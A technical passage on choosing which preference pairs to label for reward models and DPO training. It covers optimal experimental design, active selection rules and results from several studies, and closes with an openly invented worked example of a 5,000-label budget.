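In experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, while DPO on the first round's data levelled off after one pass and then sometimes got worse. The on-policy runs received new labels every round, five times as many in total, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. Another experiment used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Llama 3 8B, trained with UltraFeedback prompts, had a length-corrected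 win rate of 39.8% after one on-policy round and 45.4% after three, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. A reward model supplied the labels in both experiments.

Kim and colleagues remove the dependence on the starting policy by using optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing informative experiments. A G-optimal design distributes observations to make the largest leverage score as small as possible. A classical theorem guarantees that, with d features, this score can be as low as d. For preferences, they first find a G-optimal design over the responses to each prompt, then use a second one to decide how often each prompt should appear. This keeps the largest score below d².

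The resulting scheme has two rounds, and each takes half its responses from the design and half from the current policy. In the first round, the design half determines theta well enough for the fitted policy to cover pi*. In the second, samples from that fitted policy make the estimate of theta more precise. The scheme needs on the order of d × R²/e² labels, however badly the starting policy covered pi*. But computing the design requires considering every possible response to every prompt, which is feasible for text only with a limited pool of responses. The paper's language model experiments don't include this scheme.

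An early iterative method by Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, also draws responses from two sources. One response in each pair comes from the best policy found so far. The other can come from the reference policy if the original dataset covers both the optimum and the reference policy well. Otherwise it comes from a second policy that seeks responses whose reward is most uncertain relative to the first policy's, but moves away from the first policy only as far as the information gained justifies. This exploration removes the need for good initial coverage, although Xiong and colleagues note that uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks, so practical versions must use heuristics. As an example of mixing old and new data, they cite Llama 2, whose developers started with 1.5 million public comparisons and added 1.4 million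 during training.

### Choosing pairs by D-optimal design

Generating responses is cheap, so a developer can produce far more pairs than anyone will label and then choose among them. D-optimal design chooses the set of pairs that maximizes

log det( M + sum of p(1 − p) × z × z^T over the chosen pairs ).

Here z is the difference between the two responses' embeddings, p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first, and M is the information from earlier comparisons. The determinant grows as the uncertainty about the reward weights shrinks. Adding one pair to M increases the logarithm by

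log( 1 + p(1 − p) × z^T × M^(−1) × z ).

A pair is therefore valuable if it has high leverage and an uncertain outcome. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win, but only 0.0475 when one has a 95% chance of winning.

Suppose there are two features, length and detail, and M = [ 4, 0 ; 0, 1 ], so the existing data contain four times as much information about length as about detail.

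| Pair | Difference in (length, detail) | Predicted preference | Gain now | Gain after buying one even detail pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | (2, 0) | 50% | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Detail, even | (0, 2) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Detail, lopsided | (0, 3) | 95% | 0.36 | 0.19 |

The even detail pair is the best kind to collect first. Each one adds 1 to the bottom-right entry of M, so after three of them the data contain as much information about detail as about length, and another length pair is then as useful as another detail pair.

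D-optimal design is meant to reduce uncertainty in every direction, which may not be what the developer needs. If the candidate differs from the data only by one unit of length, collecting detail pairs does not improve the prediction for it. One length pair reduces the variance of that prediction from 0.25 to 0.20. When the developer has a specific candidate in mind, it makes more sense to choose the pairs that most reduce the leverage of that candidate's shift.

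In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply D-optimal design to the last hidden layer of a reward model, which they retrain after each batch of labels. Finding the best set among thousands of pairs is computationally infeasible, so they imagine labelling the whole pool, calculate how much the determinant depends on each pair, and take the pairs with the largest effect. This scores each pair separately, so two near-copies can both end up in the batch.

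They compared eight selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using responses and embeddings from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A reward model replaced human annotators. In each round, each rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000. The two versions of D-optimal design, one of which included past data in M, ranked test responses best and gave the most stable results over five runs. They also picked better responses in best-of-500 sampling. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved their results further. Allowing comparisons between answers to different prompts made most rules more efficient, especially the rule that chooses pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50.

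### When random selection does as well

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal and G-optimal design can waste labels on questions that the data have already answered. Suppose the estimated reward gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first interval is wider, so a rule based only on uncertainty would choose that pair, but the whole interval is above zero and the preferred response is already clear. For the second pair it isn't. Their rule chooses the pair with the largest value of

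(half-width of the interval) − |estimated gap|,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their example, d unrelated pairs all have a reward gap of 1, except one with a small gap of e. G-optimal design labels all the pairs about equally often, as random selection would, and needs on the order of d/e² labels to get every preference right. Their rule needs about d + 1/e². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, G-optimal design needs 10,000 labels and their rule needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

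The example counts every wrong preference equally, but misjudging a near-tie reduces a policy's reward only slightly. The size of the first pair's gap may matter more. Under KL regularization with beta at 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other's by 2.7, and a gap of 5 multiplies it by 148. A developer who mainly fears that the reward model overrates the candidate should therefore care about wide intervals even when they don't include zero.

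On Anthropic's preference data, Zhao and Jun found that D-optimal design did well early but then stalled. Choosing the most evenly matched pairs of responses started slowly and caught up later. Averaged over 50 runs, their own rule did well throughout. They also used the reward models to choose among eight responses from Qwen2.5 7B, which had not written any of the training data. As judged by two larger reward models, their rule did better on average than all five alternatives, including random selection. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so those comparisons show no clear difference.

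In a synthetic test with 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to even did significantly worse than every other rule, including random selection. The hard pairs all differed in the same direction, so choosing them gave little information about other directions. Other active methods have not reliably beaten random selection either. Choosing by ensemble disagreement gave no clear benefit in the experiments of Gleave and Irving or of Afrin and Shihab, and choosing pairs for connectivity helped in the experiments of Pukdee and colleagues only when rewards were large.

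Random selection is likely to be hardest to beat when the pool contains few redundant pairs or when the embedding misses the features that matter. Part of every labelling budget should also go to random pairs for testing, because pairs chosen for their difficulty make the reward model look less accurate than it is on the candidate's ordinary output.

### The candidate's own responses or better ones

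Sampling from the candidate guarantees that the data cover it, but its responses may not be good enough to learn from. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO training on a model's own responses with training on responses from the much larger Qwen2.5 72B. In both cases, a reward model chose the best and worst of five responses. Qwen's responses worked better for a lightly trained Mistral 7B model, but models that had already had extensive training did slightly better with their own. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3 8B scored 48.1% with its own responses and 46.9% with Qwen's, and Gemma 2 9B scored 68.4% with its own and 65.8% with Qwen's.

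Wang and colleagues got their best results by combining the two. The stronger model wrote the first two to eight tokens of each response, and the model in training wrote the rest. This raised the scores to 50.6% for Llama and 71.9% for Gemma. A good opening apparently helps a lot, since Gemma's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of responses written entirely by the stronger model.

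Coverage helps explain why this works. If the candidate writes everything after the first four tokens in its usual way, only those four tokens affect the density ratio. A mean ratio of 2 per token then gives only 16 for the whole response. Wang and colleagues also lowered the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 0.6, so the data cover the candidate's less likely wordings less well. At 0.8, Gemma still scored 70.6%. But they tuned the learning rate for their own method and took the on-policy DPO settings from earlier work, so tuning may account for part of the gain.

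*What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives stronger evidence that response quality matters. On UltraFeedback prompts, improving the preferred response from low to best quality, while keeping the worst response as the rejected one, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8% to 36.5%. Varying the rejected response while keeping the best response as the preferred one gave scores between 33.6% and 36.5%. Making 10% of the data on-policy, by having the model write rejected responses, raised the score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Increasing the on-policy share to 20% did not raise the score further.

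The paper also argues that DPO gives no signal to raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. Its theorem that this probability won't change at all is too strong for a real model, because DPO can shift probability to missing responses, as in Song and colleagues' counterexample.

These results are compatible with the coverage improvement principle, which concerns coverage of the *optimal* policy rather than the candidate. Both studies use automated judges to measure the quality of a policy after DPO training, and neither measures how accurately a reward model scores a new candidate. A developer needs labels on the candidate's own responses, including bad ones, to judge it, and also needs better responses to improve it.

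When comparing the candidate's responses with better ones from another model, it is safer to also include some pairs in which both responses come from the candidate. If the stronger model wins 95% of the time, each label provides less than a fifth of the information it would if both responses were equally likely to win and their embeddings differed by the same amount. The reward model may also learn to recognize the stronger model's style instead of what makes its answers better.

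### A worked budget for 5,000 labels

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has 20,000 old preference pairs, a reward model trained on them, and enough money for 5,000 new labels. One candidate policy writes concise answers and the other writes detailed ones. The developer can still run the model that wrote the old responses, so it can compute density ratios. The reward model is right on 75% of held-out pairs from the dataset, and users' prompts resemble those in the dataset.

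The developer collects 500 labels in a pilot. For each candidate, annotators compare 250 randomly chosen responses with dataset responses to the same prompts. The developer then adds the labels to the training data, refits the reward model and recalculates the scores on new responses. They measure accuracy after the pilot by cross-fitting, so they never test a model on a pair it was trained on.

| Score | Concise, before | Concise, after | Detailed, before | Detailed, after |
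|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a density ratio of at least 1,000 | 4% | 0% | 62% | 0% |
| Leverage, relative to held-out pairs | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Disagreement, relative to held-out pairs | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy implied by the reward model's margins | 76% | 76% | 78% | 77% |
| Actual accuracy | 74% | 74% | 63% | 66% |

For the concise candidate, the gap between implied and actual accuracy is 2 points, with a standard error of about 3, so the developer can reuse the dataset. The detailed candidate's gap was 15 points before the pilot and is still 11 after it. The density ratios no longer show this problem because each candidate wrote 250 of the 41,000 responses in the enlarged dataset, which limits every ratio to at most 164, however little the reward model learned from those responses. The stopping rule therefore has to depend on accuracy.

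Before buying more training labels, the developer pays for 400 direct comparisons between the two candidates, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 57%. The detailed candidate wins 58% of them. If the developer only wanted to choose between the candidates, these labels would probably be enough and the reward model wouldn't matter. But the developer also wants to train the detailed candidate further, so the reward model has to score it reliably.

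| Purpose | Labels | When to buy them |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 500 | First |
| Direct comparison of the candidates | 400 | After the pilot |
| Random test pairs from the detailed candidate, never used for training | 800 | If the detailed candidate wins |
| Up to five training batches of 600 | 3,000 | One at a time, until the stopping rule applies |
| Second labels on test pairs | 300 | If accuracy stops improving too early |

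Half of the pairs in each training batch compare two responses from the detailed candidate, and the other half compare one of its responses with one from the dataset. The developer chooses most of the pairs to reduce the leverage of the candidate's shift and picks the rest at random.

The developer stops collecting data when the reward model is at least 70% accurate on the test pairs and the gap between its implied and actual accuracy is less than 3 points. The minimum accuracy is necessary because a reward model that gave every response a 50% chance of winning would have no gap. The developer also stops if two successive batches together add less than 2 points of accuracy.

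| Training pairs with the detailed candidate's responses | Implied accuracy | Actual accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (pilot only) | 77% | 66% | 11 points |
| 850 | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| 1,450 | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The developer stops after two batches, having used 2,900 labels. With 800 test pairs, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the true gap could still be around 5 points.

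If accuracy had stalled at 65%, the developer would have bought the second labels. If two annotators agreed on only about 55% of pairs, even a perfect reward model would be right about 65% of the time, and buying more training labels would waste money.

Training the detailed candidate against the improved reward model produces a new candidate, and the 800 test pairs may no longer represent the new candidate's outputs. The remaining 2,100 labels are enough for another pilot and another test set.
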